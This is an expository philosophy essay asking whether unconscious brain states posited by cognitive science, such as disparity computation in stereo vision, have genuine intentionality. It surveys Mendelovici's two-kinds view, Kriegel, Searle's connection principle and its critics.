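# Unconscious representation in cognitive science and whether it is genuine intentionality

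## Intentionality, consciousness and the unconscious states of cognitive science

Cognitive scientists explain how people see, talk and move by supposing that the brain has states that represent things, such as the distance of an object or the grammatical structure of a sentence. Nobody is conscious of most of these states. Philosophers disagree about whether they represent things in the full sense, as a thought about Paris is about Paris, or only in a weaker sense that scientists find convenient. The question is most pressing for those who think that aboutness comes from consciousness, because on their view a state with no link to consciousness cannot be about anything.

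Intentionality is the technical name for aboutness, and has nothing special to do with acting on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace the word to the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at, and credit the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano with reviving it as the mark that separates minds from everything else. A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything. Aboutness is a strange relation because its object need not exist, as when people believe in Santa Claus. The way a thought presents its object also matters. Tom may believe that Cicero denounced Catiline without believing that Tully did, although Cicero and Tully were the same man.

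Suppose someone looks across the kitchen and sees a blue cup on the table. The experience is about the cup, and its content is that there is a blue cup on the table. This content determines when the experience is accurate. It is accurate if such a cup is there and inaccurate if the "cup" is a painted cut-out. The vehicle is the physical state that carries the content, presumably some pattern of activity in the visual parts of the brain. The pattern is neither blue nor cup-shaped. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on mental representation, the word "vehicle" is useful because it lets researchers discuss a state that might carry content, and its effects on later processing, before deciding what content it has, if any.

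There is also something it is like to see the cup. Phenomenal consciousness is this felt side of mental life, which pains, smells and visual experiences share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) contrasts it with dreamless sleep, in which a person still senses and adjusts the position of their limbs, though presumably this feels like nothing to them. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. The dispute over unconscious representation concerns phenomenal consciousness.

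### Phenomenal intentionality

For much of the twentieth century many philosophers treated the feel of an experience and its aboutness as separate matters. Phenomenal intentionality theorists think this was a mistake. On their account, having that particular bluish, cup-ish experience is all it takes to represent a blue cup; the experience does not need a causal history or an interpreter to give it a subject. They call a state of this kind, whose intentionality consciousness constitutes, a phenomenal intentional state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) separates three theses about how far such states extend:

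- **Strong:** all intentional states are phenomenal intentional states.
- **Moderate:** all intentional states either are phenomenal intentional states or hold at least partly in virtue of phenomenal intentional states.
- **Weak:** some intentional states are phenomenal intentional states.

The word "all" here covers the intentional states there actually are, not every one there could have been.

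Few philosophers defend the strong thesis, because it has trouble with beliefs that people hold without thinking about them. Most people believe that grass is green even while they are thinking about something else, and the belief does not seem to feel like anything at those times. A strong theorist has to deny that it is then an intentional state. A moderate theorist can say that it is a disposition to have conscious thoughts about grass, and that it gets its content from them. The weak thesis is far less demanding, since it allows for other intentional states that do not depend on consciousness, and many philosophers who accept it would never call themselves phenomenal intentionality theorists. "The phenomenal intentionality theory" therefore usually means the moderate thesis, of which the strong one is a special case.

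One argument for this view is that conscious experience seems to be enough for aboutness. It is hard to conceive of someone having a reddish experience without thereby representing redness. It is much less clear why a state that merely correlates with red things, as a light meter's reading might, should make redness present to anyone. Another argument is that consciousness can explain why thoughts have determinate content. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a brain state that corresponds to one corresponds to the other, yet people manage to think about rabbits. Advocates explain this by saying that the two thoughts differ in what it is like to think them. This explanation requires thoughts about abstract matters to have a distinctive feel of their own, which many philosophers cannot find through introspection. And if the physical facts do not determine content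 but consciousness does, consciousness must be something over and above the physical facts.

The moderate thesis relies on the idea that one thing can get its intentionality from another. This idea also has an older and simpler use. Dennett and Haugeland point out that the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon only because people who know of Napoleon use it to communicate, so its intentionality is derived. Original intentionality, if anything has it, does not depend on the intentionality of something else.

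Their best-known illustration is an American drinks machine that enters a certain internal state, Q, whenever someone inserts a quarter. A metal slug of the right kind also produces Q, and the owners count that as an error. If the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and composition as the American coin, Q is correct when a balboa goes in and an error when a quarter does. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so only the purposes of the people around it made Q a detection of quarters.

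Original intentionality need not be conscious intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland list Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske and John Searle as believers in original intentionality, but the three disagree about its source. Fodor and Dretske trace it to causal or informational links between inner states and the world, while Searle traces it to consciousness. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising view is that even human mental states lack original intentionality. Derived intentionality does not always pass from a user to a tool. The sentence about Napoleon gets its meaning from the minds of its readers and writers, but on the moderate theory the idle belief about grass gets its content from the believer's own conscious states.

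### Depth from two eyes

The way the visual system computes depth is a good test case. The eyes sit a few centimetres apart, so each receives a slightly different image of the same scene. In 1838, Charles Wheatstone used his stereoscope to show that this difference contributes to the perception of depth. The input is a pair of flat retinal images, and the relevant quantity is binocular disparity, the difference between an object's positions in the two images.

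The geometry is simple. Following the notation of Read (2023), in *Stereopsis without correspondence*, let α_L and α_R be the angles at which the left and right eyes see an object, measured from straight ahead. The disparity is

δ = α_R − α_L

and the average of the two angles gives the object's direction. For a cup directly in front of someone whose eyes are 6 centimetres apart, trigonometry gives δ = 2 arctan(3/d), where d is the distance in centimetres. At 50 centimetres the disparity is about 6.9 degrees; at 60 it is about 5.7. A nearer object has a larger disparity, and in principle the angle fixes the distance. Human eyes complicate the story because they turn. Neurons register disparity relative to the point on which the eyes converge, so recovering an absolute distance would also take a precise estimate of how far the eyes have rotated. The human visual system apparently lacks one,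 Read reports, which is why people judge absolute distance poorly from this cue alone while being very precise about relative depth.

Before any of this can happen, the visual system must match corresponding points in the two eyes' images. This is difficult in a scene full of leaves or gravel, where a feature in the left image resembles many features in the right. In *Neural architectures for stereo vision*, Parker, Smith and Krug (2016) credit Béla Julesz with bringing out this "correspondence problem" with the random-dot stereogram, a pair of random-dot images in which a hidden figure stands out in depth once the viewer's brain has matched the dots across the two eyes.

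The matching begins in the primary visual cortex, or V1, where many neurons receive signals from both eyes and each responds best to a particular disparity. In a standard model, such a neuron weights the pattern of light in a small patch of each eye's image, adds the two results and squares the sum. Read gives a toy case in which a black square yields −2 in either eye and a white pentagon yields +2. If both eyes see the square, the output is (−2 − 2)² = 16, and it is also 16 if both see the pentagon. If one eye sees the square and the other the pentagon, the output is (−2 + 2)² = 0. A strong response is evidence of a match at the neuron's preferred disparity, but not proof, because two quite different images can yield the same number.

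False matches are common for this reason, and also because different objects can look alike up close. For example, if one eye's image of a patch of evenly spaced vertical stripes is shifted by exactly one cycle, most of the stripes still line up, so V1 neurons tuned to several different disparities respond at once. Yet people see the patch at a single depth, the one that its edges indicate. Later processing appears to remove the false matches by combining evidence from a wider area. In models of the process, neurons tuned to the same disparity at neighbouring positions excite each other, and neurons that stand for rival matches inhibit each other. Researchers believe that perceived depth reflects activity well after V1, perhaps in the inferotemporal cortex, towards the end of the visual pathway.

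The person looking at the cup is aware of the cup and that it is nearer than the wall behind it, but not of an angle of 6.9 degrees, of sums and squares, or of the matches that later processing rejected. They usually cannot tell which eye received what. In *Reflexive attention can be driven by monocular cues without conscious access*, Fuentes and Valle-Inclán (2026) showed 48 participants a letter in one eye at a time, over 60 trials each, and none of them named the correct eye more than 55 per cent of the time. This is surprising, since guessing alone should have put eight or nine of the 48 above that figure. In *No need to invoke 'unconscious attention' to explain the perceptual advantage*, Gayet (2026) adds that people can sometimes retrieve the eye of origin, particularly for coarse patterns, and that a test given before the main task cannot establish what participants were aware of during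 it. The boundary of awareness is therefore unclear in places, but the disparity computation itself lies outside it, since nobody finds that computation by introspection.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The experience of depth is conscious, and no one in this debate doubts that it is about something. The hard cases are the states behind it. Cognitive scientists say that the early visual system "judges depth from retinal disparity", an example the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses, in its entry on personal and subpersonal explanation, of a judgment credited to part of a person and not to the whole. They talk in the same way about unconscious representations of grammar, and about the visual states that guide a reaching hand. Put that practice beside the moderate theory and a conflict appears:

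1. All intentionality is conscious or derives from consciousness.
2. Many of the states that cognitive science posits are neither conscious nor so derived.
3. Those states have intentionality.

Any two of these claims rule out the third. If a pattern of activity in V1 really is about disparity and owes nothing to consciousness, then consciousness is not the source of all intentionality. The weak theory avoids this conflict because it does not imply the first claim. Cases like the rejected matches support the second claim, because they never surface in experience and do not look like dispositions to have any particular experience. Scientific practice supports the third. Vision researchers explain what neurons do partly by what their activity stands for, and they call some of the matches false, as though that activity could misrepresent something.

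Most positions in the debate differ over which claim to give up. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, rejects the third. He argues that unconscious states that could not even in principle become conscious have no intentionality, and that supposed accounts of mental representation in such cases really describe neurophysiology and biological function. Angela Mendelovici also rejects the third claim but sees less conflict with the science, because she allows that such states are tracking representations, which correspond to things in the world or play a suitable functional role without being about anything in the full sense. David Bourget and David Pitt are willing to reject the second claim for at least some unconscious states, because they think a person can have experiences without being aware of them. Uriah Kriegel also rejects it, but because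 he thinks these states get their content from how an ideal, conscious interpreter would read them. Sam Coleman reinterprets the first claim, proposing that the mental qualities on which intentionality rests can themselves occur unconsciously. Tracking theorists such as Dretske and Ruth Millikan deny the first claim and think the right causal, informational or evolutionary links are enough for intentionality. Piccinini (2023), in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, disputes Mendelovici and Bourget's charge that such naturalistic accounts have made little progress. Philosophers who regard content as a description that scientists find useful reinterpret the third claim as describing a way of modelling the brain, not a further fact about it. Others suspect that "intentionality" changes its meaning between the first claim and the third, so there may be no contradiction to resolve.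 The same question arises for artificial neural networks, where interpretability researchers find "features", parts of a network's activity that they take to stand for properties.

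## The view that there are two kinds of representation

Anyone who denies that the unconscious states of cognitive science have intentionality must say what vision researchers are describing when they report that a neuron represents a disparity. One answer is that the neuron responds to a certain disparity and later stages of vision use the response. On this view, these facts are enough to justify the word "representation" even though the neuron's activity is not about anything. Angela Mendelovici develops this answer at length in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018).

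### Defining intentionality by pointing

Mendelovici defines "intentionality" through examples. *Primer, Proposal, and Paradigm* (Woodward 2019), a review essay on her book, quotes the definition. On this definition, intentionality is whatever feature people, in paradigm cases, sometimes notice in themselves by introspection and feel tempted to describe with words such as "about", "of" or "represent". Someone who looks at a blue cup can notice that the experience is of a cup, and someone who thinks that grass is green can notice that the thought is about grass.

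A definition of this kind works like pointing at a glass of water and saying "that stuff". Chemists can then find out what the stuff is and where else it occurs, and water deep underground counts even if nobody has seen it. Likewise, an unconscious state has intentionality if it has the feature that people notice in their conscious states. Mendelovici and Bourget (2014), in *Naturalizing Intentionality*, say explicitly that someone can fix the meaning of "intentionality" through introspection and still allow that states beyond the reach of introspection might have it.

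Other definitions would settle the question too early. If intentionality were defined as whatever cognitive scientists posit as representation, disparity neurons would have it automatically. Mendelovici and Bourget also describe a tradition, going back to Wilfrid Sellars, that treats beliefs and desires as posits of an everyday theory people use to explain one another's behaviour. Many philosophers in that tradition, including Fodor, think cognitive scientists posit intentional states too, so they see nothing odd in positing unconscious representations.

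Stratman (2021), in a review of *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, objects that Mendelovici's definition unfairly favours her theory. He is partly right. The definition does not exclude unconscious states, but all its samples are conscious, since nobody can notice an unconscious state by introspection. Each sample presents something to someone, and many also track things in the world and guide what the person does next. Early visual states probably lack intentionality if the word refers to the presenting, but they have it if the word refers to the tracking and guiding. Mendelovici therefore needs to show that what people notice in themselves is something other than tracking.

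### Tracking representation and four classes of state

A tracking representation, which Mendelovici calls a TR-representation, is a state that tracks something or has a matching functional role, whether or not it has intentionality. A state tracks something if it detects it, carries information about it, has the function of carrying that information, or corresponds to it in some other suitable way. A state's functional role is the pattern of its causes and effects. The disparity neurons in V1 easily qualify.

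A state can be a tracking representation and also have intentionality. On Mendelovici's account, the visual experience of a blue cup is such a state. If her argument about colour is right, the experience tracks something different from what it presents.

She sorts nonconscious states by two distinctions. A standing state persists whatever the person is thinking or seeing, while an occurrent state happens at a particular time. A personal state belongs to the whole person, while a subpersonal state belongs to a part, such as the visual system. Together these give four classes, and Woodward reports her view of each.

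| Class | Examples | Mendelovici's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and standing | Believing that the Acropolis is in Athens while thinking about lunch | No intentionality; having the belief is a matter of being disposed to ascribe its content to oneself |
| Subpersonal and standing | The visual system's built-in assumptions; rules of grammar | No intentionality; may be tracking representations |
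| Subpersonal and occurrent | Information processing in the visual system | No intentionality; tracking representations at most |
| Personal and occurrent | An absent-minded driver's perception of the road; blindsight | Most likely conscious after all, though the person is unaware of it |

On Mendelovici's view, people believe that the Acropolis is in Athens because they are disposed to accept that they represent it as being there. This gives the belief a derived content, and such contents can fill much of the role that beliefs have in everyday explanations. But Mendelovici does not count derived representation as intentionality. Its content is relative to whoever ascribes it, and can be indeterminate in a way that the content of conscious experience is not. Early visual states lack even derived content, because nobody looking at a cup ascribes a disparity of 6.9 degrees to themselves.

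Stratman finds the result strange. He describes a parent who believes all day that their daughter needs picking up from school at three. The belief guides what the parent does even while they are thinking about other things, yet on Mendelovici's account it has intentionality only when it comes to mind. He asks what could make the belief gain and lose intentionality in this way. Mendelovici can answer that conscious thoughts come and go all the time, since she identifies intentionality with phenomenal consciousness. But her view implies that most of what people believe at any moment is not, strictly speaking, about anything.

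### The mismatch problem

Mendelovici's first argument that tracking is not intentionality concerns colour. It relies on her distinction between a state's superficial character, which is what it seems to represent, and its deep nature, which is what the state really is. People may learn nothing about deep nature from introspection, but they can still learn which contents they have, both from introspection and from the part those contents play in reasoning and behaviour. A theory about the deep nature of intentionality implies which contents people have, so this evidence can contradict it.

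The argument runs as follows:

1. If intentionality is tracking, a colour experience represents whatever it tracks.
2. Colour experiences track surface reflectances, or something close to them. A reflectance is a surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of the light that falls on it at each wavelength.
3. Colour experiences do not represent reflectances. They represent simple qualities.
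4. So intentionality is not tracking.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. When people attend to the blue of the sky, they seem to find a plain quality spread across it, and nothing that looks like a disposition or a set of proportions. David Chalmers calls such qualities "Edenic" colours. Mendelovici and Bourget say that the evidence from reasoning and behaviour agrees with introspection. Seeing that a cup is a certain shade of blue does not enable anyone to infer how it reflects light of different wavelengths, and people do not generally treat coloured things as though they had registered such facts.

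Mendelovici and Bourget also report differences in structure. Purple looks like a mixture of red and blue, whereas pure blue does not look like a mixture, and they see nothing in the corresponding reflectances that matches this difference. Similarly, what people taste does not correspond neatly to what their tongues detect. In an example they take from Adam Pautz, the sweetener aspartame and some of its stereoisomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different spatial arrangement, are chemically very similar but taste very different, while a wide variety of chemical compounds all taste bitter.

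Some tracking theorists reply that experience represents a reflectance under a "mode of presentation", a way of thinking of it, much as someone can think of Cicero under the name "Tully". Mendelovici and Bourget answer that the mode of presentation would then account for everything people recognise as the content of the experience, so the reflectance would not be needed to explain any of it.

A better reply is that the blue people see is a reflectance, although introspection does not reveal this. Alex Byrne and David Hilbert suggested this in 2003. Mendelovici considers the identity poorly motivated, but Pautz, in his review of *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, thinks she dismisses it too quickly. A tomato looks round as well as red, and its roundness is plausibly a real property that people represent by tracking it, as Mendelovici concedes. The simplest hypothesis is that redness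 works the same way. Her alternative is less uniform, and it implies that colour experience is always illusory, because tomatoes do not have the simple quality they seem to have. She treats moods similarly, so the feel of grief would inaccurately represent a quality that nobody has ever had. Woodward can just about accept this kind of view for colours, but not for moods.

This reply explains the introspective evidence well, since people routinely fail to notice what things are made of, but it explains the structural evidence less well. If blue and purple are two reflectances, there should be some difference between those reflectances, or at least between their effects on the eye, that corresponds to purple's looking mixed and blue's not, and the tracking theorist has to find it. Pautz rejects the tracking theory, but he suspects that empirical arguments will be needed to defeat it. Theories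 that give similarity a larger role may do better. Karen Neander's, for example, combines causes and biological functions with "second-order similarity", in which relations among inner states resemble relations among the things they represent. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, maintain that colour is a challenging case even for her theory.

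Even if the mismatch argument succeeds, it covers only conscious experiences, in which people can compare what they track with what they seem to see. Nobody can make that comparison for a neuron in V1. Tracking might fail to explain the content of colour experience and still be a second, more modest way for a state to be about something.

### The sufficiency problem

Mendelovici thinks the mismatch is only a symptom of a deeper problem. In her view, tracking gives a state no content at all, because causal relations are the wrong kind of thing to produce content. Woodward reports that she calls this the "Real Problem" with tracking and functional role theories.

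Suppose that red fruit reliably causes an inner state in an animal. Evolution preserved the state because it helped the animal's ancestors find food, and the state makes the animal reach out and eat. This complete tracking account, with a functional role added, explains why the animal finds fruit, but it does not seem to explain why redness should be present to the animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on phenomenal intentionality says that it is unclear how merely tracking something could make it open to introspection, available for reasoning, or something that the animal in any sense entertains. A longer evolutionary history or a richer set of effects would only add more relations of the same sort. An experience of red, by contrast, seems enough on its own to make redness present to the animal.

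Kriegel (2013), in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, similarly distinguishes a two-place relation, in which one thing represents another, from a three-place relation, in which one thing represents another *to* someone. In the two-place sense, the rings of a tree represent its age, and a state in the dorsal stream, a visual pathway that helps to guide movement, may represent a circle. The rings can also represent the tree's age to a botanist, and the dorsal state can represent a circle to a neuroscientist, but only because the botanist and the neuroscientist have separate representations of their own. A conscious experience of a circle represents the circle to the person who has it simply by being the experience it is, without a separate representation.

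Tracking theorists might reply that a brain state can represent something to another part of the brain. On Ruth Millikan's theory, what a state represents depends on the systems that consume it, so a state in V1 could represent a disparity to the later stages that use it. Kriegel doubts that this is the same relation as representing something to a conscious person. A consumer system can be a mere part of a person, whereas things are conscious to the whole person. He also argues that being available for use is only a disposition, whereas presence in experience is an actual occurrence. But he admits that the literature contains few clear arguments that conscious states have this special subjectivity, and he thinks the idea appeals mostly because of how experience seems.

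The best reply to the sufficiency problem is that tracking may amount to aboutness even if people cannot see why it should. Someone who knew no chemistry might fail to see why a collection of H₂O molecules should be water. Tracking theorists of consciousness, such as Dretske and Michael Tye, hold a similar view about experience, and think an experience of red is itself a certain kind of tracking state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry grants that if they are right, phenomenal intentionality theory and a tracking theory could both be true. So the claim that no tracking could suffice for aboutness depends on the further claim that consciousness is not tracking, which these theorists reject.

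It is also unclear whether consciousness explains representation any better. In a reply to Mendelovici, David Papineau discusses her example of a brain in a vat that gets all its sensory signals from a computer. When this brain has an experience of a yellow ball, the computer's registers are generally in their "yellow ball" state, so the experience is accurate if the brain's states represent whatever they reliably go with. Mendelovici insists that the brain is still mistaken about something, because the real world is not as it seems to the brain, and she concludes that there must be a more basic kind of representation that comes from consciousness. Papineau thinks she is taking it on faith that the contents of this kind of representation can be about anything beyond themselves. Pautz raises a similar difficulty about truth. Mendelovici holds that contents are aspects of a person's own mental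 states and are true when they match something in the world. Pautz does not see how an aspect of an experience could match, say, an arithmetical fact.

Mendelovici and Bourget, as Piccinini explains in his reply to them, ask naturalists to argue that whatever they propose as the basis of intentionality is sufficient for it. Naturalists have their own views about what such an argument must explain. In the meantime, there is good reason not to assume that a state is about something merely because it tracks something, especially in V1, where the activity does not seem to present anything to anyone. But this does not prove that tracking is never enough, and the two-kinds view needs that stronger conclusion to exclude unconscious intentionality altogether.

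### What both sides accept

The view has an advantage that does not depend on either argument. George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson in 2007, and Mendelovici in 2018, pointed out that scientists can accept it without giving up much. As Bourget and Mendelovici summarise the point in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, everyone agrees that the unconscious states of cognitive science have functional roles, have tracking relations to things in the environment, and lack phenomenal properties. They also agree that scientists can learn a lot by treating these states as if they represented particular things. The parties disagree mainly about whether such states really have intentionality.

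Both sides accept the same equations for stereo vision and the same account of how the brain removes false matches, and they expect the same experimental results. A researcher could therefore accept Mendelovici's view without having to withdraw a paper. Searle, by contrast, presents his view as conflicting with cognitive science.

It is a little too strong to say that everyone agrees on these facts, because if Bourget and Pitt are right about experiences that go unnoticed, some supposedly unconscious states have phenomenal properties. More importantly, a tracking theorist will accept the list of facts and deny that it leaves anything out. If the right sort of tracking is intentionality, anyone who grants that V1 states track disparity in that way has already granted that they are about disparity. Both the two-kinds view and the tracking theory are therefore compatible with the science.

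The two-kinds view helps make sense of an older view that the mind's phenomenal and intentional aspects are independent of each other, which Horgan and Tienson (2002) call "separatism" in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality*. Separatists often held that consciousness would be very hard to explain in natural terms and that intentionality would be much easier. On the two-kinds view, the intentionality they expected to explain easily was tracking representation. Causes, information and evolutionary history may explain it well, but the intentionality of conscious states is still hard to explain.

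Stratman tests the view with a zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human but has no conscious experience. If intentionality is phenomenal consciousness, the zombie has no intentionality, even though it answers questions and tells stories. Stratman doubts that a creature without intentional states could do these things. He also notes that Mendelovici could reply that the zombie relies on tracking representations. That reply is consistent, but it makes tracking representation sufficient for everything people do and raises the question of what intentionality adds to explaining behaviour.

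### Where the orthodox account stops working

Kriegel instead draws the line between the representations of whole people and those of their parts. In *Personal Level Representation* he describes an orthodox account of mental representation that combines three ideas. Representation is a relation between a representing state and what it represents. That relation is probably informational, perhaps with biological functions added to handle difficult cases. The only reason to posit representations is that they help explain what an observer finds from the outside. Kriegel argues that this account is satisfactory for subpersonal states but fails in principle for the representations of whole people.

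His other work suggests where each idea fails. Against the first, he has argued that three attractive claims are inconsistent: people can represent things that do not exist, nobody can stand in a relation to something that does not exist, and representing a thing consists in standing in a relation to it. People can think about Bigfoot, so he rejects the third claim. A disparity neuron raises this problem less directly, because disparities exist and the neuron's activity varies with them. Pautz and Bourget, who are also phenomenal intentionality theorists, disagree with him and think that conscious states are relations to abstract properties or propositions.

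Informational theories of content have trouble explaining how a thought can be about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts. Adding biological functions does not help, because an animal that benefits from tracking one property benefits equally from tracking any other property that always accompanies it. It is much less obvious that a neuron in V1 has such fine-grained content, so an account that leaves the neuron's content somewhat indeterminate may be good enough.

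As for the third idea, people know about many of their own conscious thoughts first-hand, rather than positing them to explain their behaviour, and a theory of personal representation has to fit what they know. Nobody has such knowledge of V1, where explanation from the outside is the only reason to speak of representation. This brings Kriegel close to Mendelovici, whose definition begins from introspection. It also gives a more positive reason for having two notions, since the evidence for the two kinds of representation comes from different sources and one theory need not fit both.

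### Disagreement within the school

Kriegel still calls the subpersonal states representations, and elsewhere he has allowed that some of them have intentionality derived from consciousness. Horgan has done the same, with Tienson in 2002 and with Graham in 2012. Both Kriegel and Horgan disagree with Mendelovici and Searle on this point. Horgan's position is hard to determine because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites his 2007 paper with Graham and Tienson both for the reconciling claim and for the view that some nonconscious states get their intentionality from their functional relations to conscious ones.

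Kriegel illustrates how that second view could apply to vision with David Marr's "2.5D sketch", a stage of visual processing that Marr thought records the distance and slant of visible surfaces relative to the viewer. The sketch cannot become conscious in any ordinary sense, but it belongs to a system of connected states, some of which are conscious. On the view that Kriegel attributes to Horgan, his co-authors and Brian Loar, such a connection may be what makes a state intentional, and a similar state in a system with no conscious states would not be intentional.

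Mendelovici objects that one state cannot pass intentionality to another. She does not see how a causal or inferential link to a conscious state could create a new instance of intentionality. She gives some credit only to self-ascription, because taking one's own state to have a certain content can give it that content for oneself. But she thinks even this produces only derived representation and does not extend to the early visual system. Horgan and his colleagues would also have to say how much connection to conscious states is enough for intentionality. The false matches in V1 compete with the true ones and so affect what people eventually see, but people do not reason from them. It is unclear whether competing in this way would be enough to make the false matches about anything.

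## Other consciousness-first views of unconscious states

A philosopher who thinks all intentionality comes from consciousness can avoid accepting two kinds of representation by rejecting part of the science, as Searle does, by looking for unnoticed experiences that could explain the findings, or by holding that unconscious states get their content from conscious ones.

### Aspectual shape and the connection principle

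Searle calls the way a mental state presents its object the state's aspectual shape. A desire to see Hesperus, the evening star, differs in aspectual shape from a desire to see Phosphorus, the morning star, although both are desires to see Venus. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle expands the argument of his 1990 article that only a state that is conscious, or could be, has an aspectual shape.

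Searle begins with behaviour. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, perhaps because they know no chemistry, but whatever they do to get water will also get them H₂O. Asking them which they want does not settle the question, because we would then have to establish what they mean by "water" and "H₂O". He makes a similar claim about the brain. Even if a perfect scanner could show, from the firing of neurons, that a person wants water and not H₂O, its user would still be relying on a law that links firing patterns to desires, because a description of the firing does not itself specify the aspect under which the person wants water.

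Searle thinks a man in dreamless sleep can really believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado, and that this belief keeps its aspectual shape. But only neural processes are going on in the sleeper's brain, and Searle has argued that facts about neurons do not amount to an aspectual shape. His solution is that the belief consists in the brain's capacity to cause a conscious thought with that shape. Similarly, a bottle of poison on a shelf is poisonous even though it is not poisoning anyone.

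Searle concludes that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness, a claim known as the connection principle. He still counts a state as mental if repression or brain damage prevents it from becoming conscious in practice. But he denies that there are any "deep unconscious" intentional states, which would be inaccessible even in principle. He explicitly rejects unconscious inferences in vision, Marr's sketches and universal grammar, and his view would also rule out the computation of disparity.

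The step about the brain is the weakest. Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, suspects that Searle has confused a claim about what exists with a claim about what people can know. A scientist may need to infer the desire from the firing, but the firing could still be the desire. Searle also cannot say that neural activity is the wrong sort of thing to have an aspectual shape, because he thinks consciousness is a higher-level feature of the brain. Coleman (2022), in *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness*, similarly argues that if neural processes can have felt qualities when they are conscious, Searle needs a special reason for thinking that unconscious ones cannot. Coleman finds no such reason in Searle's work.

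### The reflex that steadies the eyes

Searle thinks cognitive scientists often get explanations the wrong way round. Before Darwin, people might have said that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun to survive. Biologists now say that a hormone, auxin, makes the leaves turn, and that plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. Searle calls this change an inversion of the explanation, because survival is now treated as an effect of the turning rather than as the goal that explains it. He wants the same change in the study of unconscious processes.

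His main example is the vestibulo-ocular reflex. A film shot from a car on a bumpy road shakes far more than the driver's view of the road does, because the driver's eyes turn to compensate for head movements. The driver can seem to be unconsciously following a rule to move the eyes by the same amount as the head, in the opposite direction. The reflex also looks intelligent, because it copes with any combination of head movements and adapts if the driver puts on magnifying spectacles.

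According to Searle, fluid moves in the semicircular canals of the inner ear and triggers signals along the eighth cranial nerve. These signals pass through the brain stem and cerebellum to the motor neurons that turn the eyes. The eye movement keeps the retinal image stable, which improves vision. Searle sees no need to add that the brain represents a rule. He also thinks that calling the change an improvement is a judgment people make. In his view, even a heart has no function beyond its causal relations, and people single out the pumping of blood because they care about staying alive. A match in V1 would then be false only by the standards of someone who wants the visual system to get depth right.

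In *Aspects and algorithms*, a commentary on Searle's article, Clark (1990) denies that functions depend on anyone's interests in this way. Hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, and that would be true whether or not anybody valued them. Similarly, evolution may have selected part of the visual system because it works out the shapes of objects from their shading. Many procedures can do this. They differ in how long they take with different problems and in what goes wrong after damage, so researchers can discover which one the brain uses. Clark grants that aspects may depend on consciousness, but he thinks this kind of research needs only a fact about which procedure is running. This is a good answer to Searle's claim that there is nothing between neurons and our interests, but it does not establish that the steps of the procedure are about anything.

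Noam Chomsky, in a commentary printed just before Clark's, objects that it explains nothing to replace the principles of grammar with a "hardware level" that nobody can yet describe. One could dismiss quantum theory the same way, by attributing its phenomena to unknown properties of unknown mechanisms. The reflex suits Searle because scientists know its circuitry and the supposed rule does little more than restate what the eyes do. Stereo vision also suits him fairly well, because the model in which V1 neurons add and square their inputs already describes what neurons do, and he could keep it as what he calls "speculative neurophysiology". Grammar is harder for him because the unconscious principles are most of the explanation that linguists have.

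### What could become conscious?

The connection principle depends heavily on the words "in principle". Kriegel finds two claims in Searle: that only a being capable of conscious intentional states can have any intentional states, and that each unconscious intentional state is itself potentially conscious. Searle needs the second claim, because the first is no threat to cognitive science, which studies vision and grammar in people who are conscious.

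Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle has no version of the connection principle that is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. Suppose a linguist thinks that English speakers unconsciously apply some rule about noun phrases. The linguist can admit that speakers could conceivably apply the rule consciously. If a drug one day let speakers introspect their own grammar, that would not show that the linguist had been wrong. The linguist can also admit that some thought with the same content could be conscious, because linguists consciously think about such rules all the time. Fodor and Lepore conclude that the principle conflicts with the linguist's theory only if it means that the very state now unconscious in the speaker's head could really have been conscious.

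Fodor and Lepore doubt that an unconscious state could always have been conscious. Becoming conscious usually changes what a state causes, and what a state causes is part of what makes it, for example, a doubt rather than a belief. If the change is large enough, the conscious state may be a different state altogether. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, they can often guess its first letter and number of syllables. On a standard account, the mental entry for the word is active but below the threshold for consciousness, and its effects change drastically once it crosses that threshold. Perhaps, then, an unconscious groping for the word could never have been a conscious recollection of it, just as some shouts could not have been whispers. Fodor and Lepore admit that this objection is technical and that they do not know whether the two states could be the same.

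Searle published a reply in 1994, but his book already suggests one. There he requires only that an unconscious state be able to cause a conscious thought with the right aspectual shape. It does not have to become that thought, just as poison does not have to turn into the illness it causes. The tip-of-the-tongue state meets this requirement because it can lead to recalling the word. Disparity signals in V1 seem to fail it, since they help to cause an experience of depth but not of an angle of 6.9 degrees. So this version does conflict with cognitive science, and it avoids the puzzle about whether one state could have been another.

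Linguists pose a problem for the causal account, however. A linguist's unconscious grammar presumably helps cause the judgments about sentences from which the linguist works out the rule, and so helps cause conscious thoughts about that rule. Searle distinguishes between being conscious of something as the object of a thought and the mental state itself being conscious. Schröder argues that this distinction does not solve the problem. The distinction also seems to bring back the question the causal account was supposed to avoid, whether the unconscious state itself could be conscious.

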